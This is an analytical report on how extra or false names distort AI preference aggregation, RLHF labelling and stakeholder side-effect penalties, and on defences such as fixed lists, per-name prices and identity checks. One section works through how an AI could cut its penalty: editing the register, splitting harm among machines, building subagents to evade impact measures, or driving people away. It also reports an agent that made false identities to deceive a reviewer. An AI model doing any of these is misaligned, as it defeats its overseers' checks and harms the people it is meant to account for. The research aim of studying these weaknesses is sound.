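Recent proposals for making AI training resistant to lying can be tested for resistance to extra names. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model should combine the preferences of people who disagree. It represents each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of the model's choices, and measures welfare relative to a model that chooses at random.

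One of their rules is the random dictatorship, which answers each question as one randomly drawn person would. The designer fixes each person's chance of being drawn before anyone reports a preference. They prove that nobody gains by lying, whatever those chances are, and that a single model can reproduce the rule's average effect exactly or as closely as desired.

The proof still holds if Ana is on the list twice, since she gains nothing by lying under either name. But if every name has an equal chance, her second name raises the chance of day work from 1/3 to 1/2. The effect is smaller in a large group. Among the 2,387 annotators in one of their datasets, a second name would raise a person's share from about 0.04% to 0.08%, and a 10% share would take 266 names.

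Their results also cover ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce the answers people prefer when comparing its outputs. When developers pool the comparisons without regard to who made them, the trained model has the same average effect on welfare as answering each question the way a randomly drawn labeller would. A person's influence then depends on how many comparisons they contribute, and extra names help mainly by getting around limits on each account. For the Moral Machine, a collection of judgments about self-driving car accidents, Wojtowicz and colleagues kept annotators with 100 to 500 responses and screened out bots. A person with two accounts could stay within that limit and still contribute 1,000 responses.

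Their only step against false participants is to screen out bots. But they note that, in pooled training, who enters the labelling pool already determines each person's influence, and they leave the question of who should decide this to governance.

Their framework contains a false-name-proof rule, although they don't single it out. They prove that a rule is strategy-proof if it settles each question by a vote, never makes an answer less likely when that answer gets an extra vote, and always follows a unanimous vote. The unanimity rule, which tosses a coin whenever anybody disagrees, meets these conditions, and applying it to each question also removes any gain from extra names. However, in the dataset with 2,387 annotators the majority side averages about 80%, so somebody would disagree on nearly every question and the model would answer almost everything at random.

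### Floors under each person's welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose harm bounds, which maximise total welfare while keeping every person above a set floor. In the drilling example, let $p$ be the chance of night work, let Ana's welfare be $-6(p - \tfrac12)$, and let Ben's and Chen's each be $4(p-\tfrac12)$. Each name has equal weight in the total. The table shows how the chance of night work under harm bounds responds to a second name.

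| Rule | Ana listed once | Ana listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 67% | 50% |
| Highest total, no floor | 100% | 0% |
| Highest total, floor of −1 for each name | 67% | 25% |
| Highest total, floor of 0 for each name | 50% | 50% |

With a floor of −1, Ana's single record limits the chance of night work to 67%, the point at which she loses exactly 1. Her second record has the same floor, so it doesn't change that limit. But it makes the total that the rule maximises favour day work, so the robot moves toward day until Ben and Chen reach their own floors. With a floor of 0, any disagreement forces a coin toss and duplicates have no effect, so this is the unanimity rule again.

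A designer could keep extra names from shifting the total by giving weight only to known residents while guaranteeing the floor to every name. Copies of Ana would then change nothing, but a new name with a stronger claim would. If it claims to lose 60 where Ana loses 6, a floor of −1 cuts the chance of night work from 67% to 52%. Ana could get the same result by exaggerating under her own name. Wojtowicz and colleagues also test a relative floor, under which each person can lose at most 5% of the best welfare available to them. Exaggerating doesn't help here, because the floor grows with the claimed loss. But any single name that opposes night work then limits its chance to 52.5%, however many people want it.

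Their experiments show how much even a single name can hurt everyone else under such bounds. On the dataset with 2,387 annotators, a few people whose floors were binding caused almost all of the loss, and removing one of them left everybody else better off. An invented annotator with unusual preferences could cause the same kind of loss.

They measure each participant's effect on the others by comparing models trained with and without that person's data. Duplicates distort this measure as they distort the payments in a Vickrey auction. Under the random dictatorship, Ana's single record lowers Ben's welfare by 1.33. If she has two records, removing either one raises his welfare by only 0.67, so the two appear to lower it by 1.33 in total, when together they lower it by 2.

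### The median labeller

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single labeller who overstates a preference can make the policy learned by one existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that with $k$ labellers, any fully strategy-proof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. Their own method avoids this limit, but it needs an additional assumption and leaves labellers a small incentive to lie.

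The method works as follows:

1. For each labeller, estimate how much weight that person puts on each feature of the model's behaviour, along with a range of uncertainty.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the uncertainty allows.

The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons each labeller makes.

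The added assumption is that a policy can set each feature anywhere within its range, independently of the others. With plenty of data, the best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. The median is positive when more than half of the labellers' weights are positive, so on this report's own reading, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

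One person using several names can therefore defeat it. Suppose 100 labellers disagree about a feature, and Ana is among the 40 who want more of it. If she labels under 22 names, her side has 61 votes against 60 and the feature goes to its maximum. She can report her preferences honestly under all 22 names, so the guarantee against lying still holds. Conitzer and Yokoo note that one person can move the median of online ratings to practically any value by rating often enough. Ana has to complete a separate set of comparisons under each name, though, which takes work unless a program does the labelling.

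Kleine Buening and colleagues model a fixed set of labellers, assume it represents the population, and let each labeller change only the preferences they report. Part of their error bound shrinks as the number of labellers grows, because more people represent the population better. If one person uses twenty-two names, the calculated bound shrinks even though the population is no better represented.

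A possible repair is the target rule from the bus-stop example. For each feature, it would use a point fixed in advance if that point lies between the lowest and highest reported weights, and otherwise the reported weight nearest to it. If the point is zero, the result is zero whenever labellers disagree about the direction, so one dissenter among 100 is enough to cancel a feature. Refining the median would not avoid this problem, because Todo, Okada and Yokoo cite a proof that for any false-name-proof and efficient rule in their setting, there is a rule that ignores how many people hold each position and leaves every participant equally satisfied.

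### When an extra name corrects a weight

Some extra names are legitimate. Suppose Ben and Chen share an apartment, and the register has one record per apartment with a loss of 4. The robot compares 6 for night with 4 for day and drills by day, though the two men's combined loss is 8. If Chen gets his own record, the day total rises to 8 and the robot correctly switches to night. The register then shows two names for one apartment, as it does when Ana appears twice, but here the second name makes the count accurate.

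Whether an extra name is a correction or an exploit depends on what weight would be fair. If each person's loss should count once, extra names are corrections until the person's recorded losses add up to the true loss, and exploits after that. Suppose the designer mistakenly gave Ana a coefficient of 0.5, so her loss of 6 counts as 3. A second record brings the night total to 6, her true loss. A third brings it to 9, and the robot moves to the day.

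A designer might also have chosen a coefficient of 0.5 deliberately. Alamdari and colleagues let designers care more about some agents than others, and a second record for the same person then overrides that choice. The people with the least weight also don't necessarily have the most names, since extra accounts take time and skill. A false-name-proof rule prevents people from using extra names to correct an unfairly low weight as well as to abuse the system, so an undercounted person has to persuade the designer to change the weight.

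If everybody adds names, the corrections and the abuses can cancel out, but the total penalty still grows. With two records each for Ana, Ben and Chen, the penalty is 12 for night work and 16 for day work, so the robot still prefers night. Relative to the task reward, though, doubling the records has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. If $\beta = 1$ and the reward for repairing the wall is 10, the robot would do the repair at night with single records, for a net score of 4. With doubled records, the net score is −2, so the robot doesn't repair the wall.

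## When the AI adds names or divides itself

Unlike Ana, an AI that earns more by drilling at night wants a lower penalty, and it can do things no resident can. If it keeps the building's register, it can open, split and delete records. It can also influence who lives in the building and hand the drilling to another machine.

The voting theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that a rule picks the outcome from people's ballots, whereas here the AI picks the outcome and the rule only scores it. A rule that gives residents no reason to use extra names can therefore still give the AI a reason to change the list. Under the veto, for example, Ana gains nothing from a second record, but the robot can lift the veto by deleting her only record.

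Alamdari and colleagues noticed that an AI could also avoid their penalty without adding names. The AI receives the extra term only in a final state, so if it expects a penalty there, it may do better by never finishing. They proved that the best policy does finish if the AI loses some reward at every step, later rewards count in full, and the AI can finish from any state.

Arguments like this assume an AI that works out how to maximise its reward, which trained systems may not do. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when a learning system behaves as if the incentive were absent, and warns that a change in training can reveal it. Alexander Turner, who has worked on side-effect penalties for years, now argues that reward shapes an AI's behaviour during training without becoming its goal. The examples below therefore show which actions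 a penalty would reward, but how often a trained system would take them has to be tested.

### Names that offset or dilute a loss

Suppose each of the three residents has a welfare of 10 when nobody drills, and night drilling lowers Ana's to 4. The job earns the robot 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The robot can also add nine names to the register, each with a welfare of 10 that the drilling doesn't affect. The table, calculated for this report, compares the robot's score for doing the job with its score for leaving the wall and the register alone.

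| Formula | Three residents | Nine names added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of values | 1 − 6 = −5 | 1 − 6 + 90 = 85 |
| Average of values, or of losses | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Sum of losses | 1 − 6 = −5 | 1 − 6 = −5 |
| Maximum loss | 1 − 6 = −5 | 1 − 6 = −5 |

Under a sum of values, every well-off name counts as a benefit, so adding a single name would outweigh Ana's loss. Under an average, adding nine unaffected names spreads her loss of 6 over twelve people instead of three, which cuts the penalty from 2 to 0.5, so a job worth 1 becomes worthwhile. Under a sum or a maximum of losses, the extra names contribute zeros and change nothing.

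The formulas in *Be Considerate* can have either weakness, depending on how a designer sets the coefficients and probabilities. If the software gives every new name its own coefficient of 1, well-off names offset harm. The basic and loss-only versions are averages, because their probabilities must add up to 1. If the software estimates those probabilities by counting names, the nine added names cut the probability of Ana's value function from 1/3 to 1/12. Counting only losses protects the penalty if the formula adds up the losses without dividing by the number of names.

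Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed an objective under which well-off newcomers never make up for harm to somebody else. Their AI tries to preserve people's power, meaning the range of goals each person could attain. They measure power in bits, so that somebody who can choose among four goals and be sure of attaining the chosen one has 2 bits. The total for a group is

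$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power. One of their axioms requires that adding an all-powerful person leaves $P$ unchanged.

The figures in this paragraph were calculated for this report from Heitzig and Potham's formula with $\xi = 1$. Three residents with 2 bits each have a total of 0.415. If drilling cuts Ana to 1 bit, the total falls to 0. Adding a newcomer with 10 bits leaves it just below 0, so the newcomer doesn't compensate for what Ana lost. But if Ana disappears from the list, the total rises to 1, higher than before the drilling. Any real newcomer also lowers the total at least slightly, so an AI with this objective would have some reason to prefer a smaller population. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that very large settings are likely to raise questions of population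 ethics and of who counts as human, and they leave both open.

### Dividing the harm and dividing the machine

An AI that benefits from night work would have a reason to split Ana's loss into parts, because the parts lower a maximum and can fall below a threshold. It could also get this effect by dividing the work among several machines, without changing the register.

Suppose the penalty ignores losses below 3, and the designer penalizes each machine for the loss it adds. If three robots drill one after another and each causes Ana a loss of 2, none incurs a penalty, although Ana loses 6. Squaring the losses would also lower the total penalty when the work is divided this way, but simply adding them up would not.

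The plain sum also fails when two robots cause the same loss. Suppose Ana wakes up if any drill is running, and loses 6 whether there is one drill or two. Two robots drill at the same moment, and the penalty compares each robot's act with what would have happened if that robot alone had stayed idle. The other drill would have woken Ana anyway, so each robot's penalty is 0, and the penalties add up to 0 for a loss of 6. The two names that bid 100 each in the Vickrey auction paid nothing for the same reason.

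In the earlier example with the contractor's fan, splitting raised the AI's charge because the harm required every machine, whereas here one machine is enough to cause the harm. Charging each robot its Shapley share of 3 would restore the full penalty of 6. A single baseline in which all the AI's machines are idle would also restore it, but the designer would have to know which machines are the AI's.

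### An agent that the AI builds

Some side-effect penalties measure only the AI's own abilities. Relative reachability, proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, averages how much harder each state of the world has become for the AI to reach. Attainable utility, proposed by Turner and others, penalises any change in how well the AI could pursue a set of other goals, including increases, to discourage it from accumulating power. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) call such measures indexical because they depend on which agent is doing the measuring. If the AI builds another agent (a subagent), these penalties leave out what the subagent can do.

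In 2020, Stuart Armstrong worked out which of these penalties still restrain an AI that has a subagent. His argument starts from the fact that the AI and subagent together can do at least as much as the AI can when the subagent follows its own program.

- **Penalties for losing ability hold.** If the AI can still reach a state, so can the pair, so the pair's real loss of ability is never larger than the loss the penalty records. Relative reachability is of this kind.
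- **Penalties for gaining ability fail.** The pair can become much more powerful while the AI's own measured ability stays where it was.
- **Penalties for any change half hold.** The pair can't become weaker than the penalty allows, but it can become stronger. Attainable utility is of this kind, and it loses the half that matters most for its purpose.

A penalty for gaining ability still limits how well the AI and its subagent actually do on the goals the penalty measures, but it no longer limits how well they could do if they tried. Armstrong remarked that the reverse would have been better for low-impact AI.

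Naiff and Goel state two conditions for the evasion to work. The AI must no longer control the subagent when the subagent begins to act, because otherwise the subagent's actions count as the AI's own. Building the subagent must also not itself incur a large penalty. According to their review, Armstrong found both conditions easy to meet. They add that the AI could avoid the penalty without a subagent, by persuading a person to act for it. They also point out that withstanding subagents does not make relative reachability safe, because a sufficiently powerful AI could do serious harm and still keep every state within its own reach.

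Turner replied that the penalty could measure the AI's ability to pursue its main goal instead of other goals, and count only increases. The AI could then no longer get better at its main goal while keeping its measured ability low. But the penalty would still depend on a comparison with doing nothing, and Armstrong objected that an AI with a subagent could do nothing and incur no penalty from then on. More generally, Armstrong argued, an AI can undermine the measure if it can restrict its own future actions. Turner basically agreed, but thought the problem was more likely to be solved by a better design than to defeat the whole approach.

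A more direct remedy would be to penalise the creation of subagents. That requires a general definition of a subagent, which Armstrong, in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, called a tricky unsolved problem and probably an unsolvable one. Another participant in that discussion replied that no definition is necessary. They argued that if the penalty covers any departure from the starting state and the designer projects the consequences forward, creating a subagent is penalised for whatever the subagent goes on to do. Armstrong objected that this penalty has to be larger than the penalty for the useful things the designer wants the AI to do, and creating a subagent might incur a smaller penalty than any of them.

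A stakeholder penalty is less vulnerable to subagents, because it measures what happens to Ana and not what the robot can do. Naiff and Goel note that subagents make no difference to measures of this type, such as a long list of facts about the world that the AI should leave as they are. Suppose the robot builds a second machine that drills at night. Ana still loses 6, and the penalty for building the machine includes that loss if the designer traces the consequences far enough. If the designer compares only one step at a time, the penalty misses the loss. Building the machine wakes nobody, and afterwards the machine drills whether or not the robot acts, so no later step adds harm.

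The subagent might also end up on the list of stakeholders. An AI could build an agent whose goals are very easy to satisfy, and a sum of values would then include one more satisfied stakeholder. Like the earlier stakeholder example, this is an inference from the formulas, and nobody appears to have tested it.

### Driving people off the list

A system can also shorten the list without deleting a record, by treating some people so badly that they leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied services that developers repeatedly retrain on data from their remaining users. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and received almost equally accurate predictions. Users left in proportion to the errors they saw. Chance differences made one group slightly smaller, the retrained model then served that group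 slightly worse, and more of its members left. After 500 rounds, almost none of that group remained.

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that a model's overall accuracy can even improve as the group it serves badly shrinks, because that group counts for less in the average. The model minimises average loss over the people who are present, and those who suffer most are the most likely to be absent. This can happen even though driving people away is no part of the model's objective. If the night drilling drives Ana out of the building, her loss disappears from the register in the same way.

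*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* gives an example of a reward that can favour such changes. Designers judge a recommendation system by how accurately it predicts what users will click. The system can raise its accuracy by serving its users better, as they intend, or by bringing about a different mix of users who are easier to predict.

Hashimoto and colleagues respond by minimising the worst loss that any group above a minimum size could suffer, without knowing who belongs to which group. In their examples, this kept the smaller group from shrinking away. But a single resident in a large building would fall below most such minimums, so the method would not protect them.

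### Fixing the list before the AI acts

If the AI can gain by changing the list, the designer can score its actions against a list that those actions don't affect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give a general method of this kind in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Their examples include people's political beliefs. The list of stakeholders seems to qualify, although they don't discuss it.

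Their method scores each action as if it had no influence on the delicate part. In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent does so. The agent trained by their method evaluates every plan as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent notices and takes the short route.

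In the building example, the method would remove any reason for the robot to add nine names, because it would evaluate the drilling as if they weren't there. It would also remove any reason to drive Ana out. The designer still has to choose which list to use, and each choice treats newcomers differently. The table is this report's own application of the options that Farquhar and colleagues describe for delicate states in general.

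| List that the penalty uses | Dev moves in for his own reasons | The robot adds nine names | The robot drives Ana out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register after the act | He counts | They count | She no longer counts |
| The register on the first day | He never counts | They never count | She still counts |
| The register at each decision | He counts from then on | They bring no gain in advance, but count once they exist | It brings no gain in advance, but she stops counting once she has left |
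| A forecast of the register under a trusted default policy | He counts if the forecast includes him | They don't count | She still counts |

The main objection to a list fixed on the first day is that it leaves out real newcomers like Dev. The robot could drill beside his bed every night without a penalty. In a building with high turnover, most people on the list would soon have left.

Updating the list at each decision solves that problem but lets the AI benefit from accidents. When Farquhar and colleagues gave their agent a 10% chance of a random action at every step, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by mistake and then took the short way, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. They regard this flexibility as mostly desirable. It is less desirable with a register, because a robot that found nine duplicate records after a software fault would then drill.

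The forecast is the most accurate option if somebody can make it. It counts Dev even if the robot has talked the landlord out of giving him a lease. But it leaves out people who are there only because of something the AI did. If the robot converts the attic into an apartment and somebody moves in, no forecast under the default policy includes that tenant.

Keeping the list fixed is different from penalising changes to it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested a penalty for departures from the initial state in an environment where patterns grow and change. In the levels where new patterns kept appearing, the penalty made the agent less safe, because it had an incentive to destroy them to bring the world closer to its starting point. A robot penalised for every change in the register would have a similar reason to get rid of Dev. A penalty that merely leaves him out is also bad, because it makes the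 robot indifferent to him, but it doesn't give the robot that reason.

Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent accidental changes. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommendation service, where they treated users' preferences as delicate. It slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only where an AI's ordinary behaviour rarely does harm by accident, a property they call stability and consider hard to prove. A register could easily lack this property. If the robot opened a new record for every maintenance visit, a penalty averaged over the records would weaken with each visit, even if the robot gained nothing from it.

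### Counting losses, and the trouble with newcomers

If the penalty sums losses instead of values, the AI cannot gain by adding names, but it also gets no credit for helping. A robot would have no reason to prefer a way of repairing the wall that also fixes a neighbour's heating over one that doesn't.

It also creates a problem with people who arrive later, because they have no welfare in the baseline to compare against. If the designer uses their welfare on arrival instead, newcomers can increase the penalty but never reduce it, so the AI has a reason to keep people out. Suppose the robot handles applications for vacant apartments and expects to reduce each resident's welfare by 1 over the coming year. With $\beta = 1$, turning an applicant away lowers its penalty by 1, unless it is also penalized for what the applicant loses.

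So an open list of losses gives the AI a reason to prevent arrivals, and a closed list gives it no reason to avoid harming the people who do arrive. The forecast avoids both problems for anybody it includes. An applicant who would otherwise have moved in has a baseline, so losing the apartment counts as a loss. The designer still has to decide what is owed to people outside the forecast, which is the question in population ethics that Heitzig and Potham leave open.

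### Keeping the checks away from the AI

None of this helps if the AI decides which records are genuine. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs, and gives design principles against each. In a stakeholder penalty, the aggregator is part of the function and the register is one of its inputs. A designer who locks the function but lets the AI edit the register has prevented only the first kind of tampering.

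The AI can also hold the list of stakeholders itself. Naiff and Goel point out that an AI estimates its impact with its own model of the world, so it can lower the estimate by distorting the model. They think the incentive to do this is stronger than for ordinary reward tampering, because underestimating its impact also leaves the AI freer to pursue its goals in the real world. A robot that detects residents with its own sensors could learn to overlook some of them. The obvious precaution is to have separate people or systems maintain the list and confirm identities.

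Outside checkers know less than the AI, however. The robot may be the first to notice that somebody is subletting a room, and a register that excludes its observations leaves that person out. One compromise would be to let the AI propose additions when the penalty is a sum of losses, since additions can then only raise it, and to let only somebody else delete or merge entries or change the recorded losses. This would stop the AI from lowering its penalty by editing the register, but Ana could still try to get the robot to propose her twice.

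An AI may also try to deceive checkers. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent created false identities to try to win a human reviewer's approval, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The reviewer refused. The testers had deliberately allowed open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent was trying to complete a task and faced no stakeholder penalty, but a reviewer who approves names for a register could face the same kind of pressure.

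## Making extra names costly, and checking some of them

Conitzer's theorem on anonymous voting assumes that creating extra names requires no effort, but even opening an e-mail account takes a few minutes. A designer can write a rule that accounts for this effort, or can check that some of the names belong to different people. Either approach allows rules that come much closer to a majority vote than the unanimity rule does.

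### A vote in which each extra name has a price

In Wagman and Conitzer's model, each voter gets 1 if their preferred option wins and 0 if it loses. The first vote is free, and each further vote costs $c$. Under majority rule, an extra vote that breaks a tie raises the voter's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, a gain of 0.5. Majority rule therefore discourages extra names only if each one costs at least half of what the voter has at stake, far more than the trouble of opening an account.

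Their rule spreads that jump over many votes. If both options have at least one vote, the leading option wins with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \tfrac12 + c \times \text{lead}\right)$$

and an option with all the votes always wins. An extra vote then adds at most $c$ to the voter's chance, so it is never worth more than its price. Conitzer and Yokoo illustrate the rule with prices of 0.01 and 0.05. The table shows the leading option's chance of winning.

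| Lead | Majority rule | Price of 0.01 | Price of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 51% | 55% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When each extra name has a price of $c = 0.01$, an option that is 25 votes ahead still loses a quarter of the time. No rule can give the leading option a better chance of winning, at any lead, if it treats the options alike, satisfies participation and leaves nothing to gain from extra names at that price. Treating the options alike gives each a 50% chance in a tie, and each further vote can add at most $c$, so a lead of $t$ votes gives a chance of at most $\tfrac12 + tc$.

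Unlike the unanimity rule, this rule becomes more likely to choose the majority's option as the population grows. Wagman and Conitzer prove that the probability tends to 1, because chance affects the result only when the lead is below $1/(2c)$, and such close results become rare in a large population. The next table gives new calculations of the approximate chance that the rule picks the minority's option when voters are equally likely to prefer either option, which is the least favourable case.

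| Voters | Price of 0.01 | Price of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.2% |

The designer needs only a lower bound on what a name costs any voter. Wagman (2009), in *Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions*, also considers prices that vary with the number of names a person already has. In one case a second name costs 0.25, a third costs another 0.05, and each later name costs at least 0.25. A designer who went by the cheapest name would raise the chance by 0.05 per vote, but steps of 0.15 are also safe because one extra vote gains 0.15 and costs 0.25, two gain 0.30 and cost 0.30, and three gain 0.45 and cost at least 0.55.

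The guarantee fails if voters share the cost. Suppose the price is 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. Two allies can buy one extra vote together, paying 0.075 each, and each gains 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that withstands such groups, but its steps shrink as the winning side grows. At a price of 0.1, if between a third and two thirds of the population supports each option, the rule picks the minority's option at least 40% of the time in the limit of a large population.

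Much less is known about votes with more than two options. Wagman and Conitzer give a best rule for three options, assuming that voters care only about their favourite. For four or more, they give upper bounds and a computational method. For rules that allocate a good, *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) leaves open whether a small price per name would allow many more Sybil-proof rules.

### What the price of a name implies for a penalty

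The same reasoning limits how many names a bystander would buy to influence a robot. Let $B$ be the most that a resident could gain from a change in the robot's decision, and let each name after the first cost $c$, in the same units. Holding $k$ names costs $(k-1)c$, and a rational person doesn't spend more than $B$, so

$$k \le 1 + \frac{B}{c}$$

Ana has 6 at stake in the drilling. If an extra record costs 2, she would hold at most four names, and if it costs more than 6, she would hold only one. When the penalty is a sum, this cap on names means, by the earlier bound, that the robot's choice does at most $k$ times as much harm as the least harmful act. The cap of four is loose, because Ana needs only one duplicate to move the drilling to the day and has no reason to add a third name.

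$B$ has to cover every decision that the name will affect. If Ana pays 2 once for a record that lasts a year, and the robot drills every month, her stake over the year is 72 and the cap rises from 4 names to 37. A recurring charge avoids this. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* uses a recurring charge for maintaining identities and requires it to cover what a controller gains from them. The charge can fall as the market grows, because the controller gains less from misreporting under each identity, and also has less influence on prices if its share of the identities shrinks.

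A designer can also copy the gradual voting rule, so that nobody wants a second record. Let $N$ and $D$ be the total registered losses from night and day work, and let the robot work by day with probability $\tfrac12 + s(N-D)$, kept between 0 and 1. If somebody loses $L$ from night work, registering a second record raises the chance of day work by at most $sL$, which is worth at most $sL^2$ to them. If nobody loses more than $L$, setting $s = c/L^2$ ensures that this gain never exceeds $c$, the cost of registering a second record.

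In the apartment building, with $L=6$ and a price of 0.9 per record, $s$ is 0.025. The robot works by day 45% of the time with the correct list and 60% of the time if Ana appears twice. That 15-point increase is worth 0.9 to her, exactly the price of the extra record. The drawback is that the expected total loss with the correct list is 6.9, compared with 6 if the robot always worked at night. This matters less in a large building, since the robot always chooses the smaller total once the gap between the totals reaches 20. The robot also has to measure the losses itself, because people could otherwise claim larger losses under one name for free.

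### When the cap is too high to help

The cap depends on the ratio of stake to price. Suppose a hotel would save $50,000 if the robot did its noisy work at another time, and a new account costs the hotel 10 cents. The cap is then 500,001 names. The gradual voting rule does no better, since each vote could move the result by only 0.000002, so an option would need a lead of 250,000 votes to be sure of winning. If voters split 51% to 49%, that would take about 12.5 million voters.

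One payment may also buy several names. *Identity Amortization* (2026) gives defenders a procedure for checking whether a resource meant to make each identity expensive can be paid for once and used for many. The term comes from studies of phone-verified accounts. If one phone number can verify ten accounts, and Ana already owns a phone, the cap in the earlier example rises from 4 names to 40. *Identity Amortization* doesn't claim that every system has this weakness.

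The price of an extra name also differs between people. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna point out that researchers have usually assumed one of three extremes. Ordinary mechanism design in effect makes extra names infinitely expensive for everybody, work on Sybil attacks makes them affordable for one attacker and infinitely expensive for everyone else, and most work on false names makes them free. In their model, the cost can depend on how many names a person has and how many the others have, because prices could rise if everybody bought from the same supplier. Most of their results, however, use one fixed price per name.

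Unequal prices are a serious problem for the gradual rule. The designer has to set the steps by the lowest price anyone pays, so one company that can make accounts for almost nothing pushes the rule toward a coin toss for everyone. If the steps were based on what a typical tenant pays, that company would buy as many names as it needed.

Even when everyone pays the same price, the names can be pure waste. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna work out what happens when all the players in the shared-prize game buy names. Each of $n$ players buys about

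$$\frac{R}{c}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

names, where $R$ is the prize. With a prize of 10, a price of 0.1 and four players, that is 18 or 19 names each. Every player still gets about a quarter of the prize, but the names have used up three quarters of its value. To discourage extra names at any price, however small, the organisers would have to shrink the prize as more names join. Among rules that divide the payout equally, the best one pays out half of the prize to four players and about 2% of it to ten.

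Extra names are more powerful if their owner can commit each of them to act independently. In one example from the same paper, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A firm gains nothing by simply dividing its output among several names, because the price depends only on the total. But it can gain if it binds each name to act as a separate profit-seeking company, for instance with a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) or by handing each name's decisions to an AI.

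When there are ten rivals and each name costs 0.001, the firm earns the most by using eleven names. The rivals see 21 companies instead of 11, and each cuts its output from 0.83 to 0.45. By the paper's formula, the firm's profit rises from about 0.69 to 2.26.

Something similar could happen with a register that records only the people who complain. If Ben and Chen saw a long list of complaints against night work, all certain to stay on file, they might decide filing their own was pointless. This is only an analogy, because the theorem behind the example concerns games among players, not penalties.

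### Asking some of the names for proof

Checking everybody's identity is expensive and removes the benefits of anonymity. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposed checking only the names that could matter. After everybody votes or bids, the organiser asks for proof of identity for selected names. A person using several names can provide proof for only one of them, because using the same papers twice would reveal the deception. The organiser removes every name for which no proof is provided and starts again with the rest, possibly checking more names.

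The organiser must find every group of two or more names that could all belong to one person and would have given that person a better result than a single name. Checking at least two names in each of these groups is necessary and sufficient to make extra names useless.

Suppose day work beats night work by 60 votes to 40. If one person cast 20 of the day votes, the extra names made no difference, since day would still have won 41 to 40 with a single vote from that person. If one person cast 21, the extra names changed the result, which would otherwise have been a tie. So the organiser has to check enough names that any group of 21 day voters includes at least two checked ones. Checking 41 of the 60 does this, since only 19 remain unchecked.

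In general, the organiser checks one more name on the winning side than there are names on the losing side, and none on the losing side. A result of 90 to 10 requires 11 checks, and 51 to 49 requires 50. If everybody understands the rule, nobody uses extra names and every request gets an answer. The organiser still has to send the requests, because otherwise people would start using extra names again.

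In the apartment building, Ana's two records raise the penalty for night work to 12, against 8 for day work, so the robot plans to drill by day. If one person holds both records, that person gained from the second, so the designer asks for proof that each belongs to a different person. Ana can provide proof for only one. The designer deletes the other, which lowers the night penalty to 6, below the 8 for day work, so the robot would now drill at night.

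Ben's and Chen's records are now the suspicious pair. If they were two copies of one person's loss of 4, the correct day total would be 4 and the robot should drill by day. Both men show their papers, so the robot drills at night. The designer has now checked all four names, so partial verification saves no checks in this small building.

A larger building needs fewer checks, particularly if names also have a price. Suppose the registered losses are 400 for night work and 380 for day work, nobody loses more than 6, and each person can register at most four names. One person's three extra records can have added at most 18 to the night total, which is less than the gap of 20, so no checks are necessary. If the gap were 10, two extra records could have added 12 and changed the outcome, so the designer would have to check some of the opponents of night work.

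The method looks for second names, so it can miss an invented person. Dora's record, with its loss of 5, is enough to move the drilling to the day, but the method would miss it because one record is not a group. To catch it, the designer would also have to check any single name whose removal would change the decision. Every deletion lowers a sum of losses, so someone other than the AI should send the requests.

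### Using the links between accounts

When Conitzer and Yokoo wrote in 2010, researchers on Sybil attacks had explored using social networks to limit false names. The organiser has to know which accounts are linked, as Facebook did when it polled its users about its terms of use in 2009. Anybody can open ten accounts and link them to one another, but other people are unlikely to accept a link from an account they don't recognise. If a cheat's false accounts are linked only to one another and to the cheat's real account, removing the real account cuts them off from everybody else.

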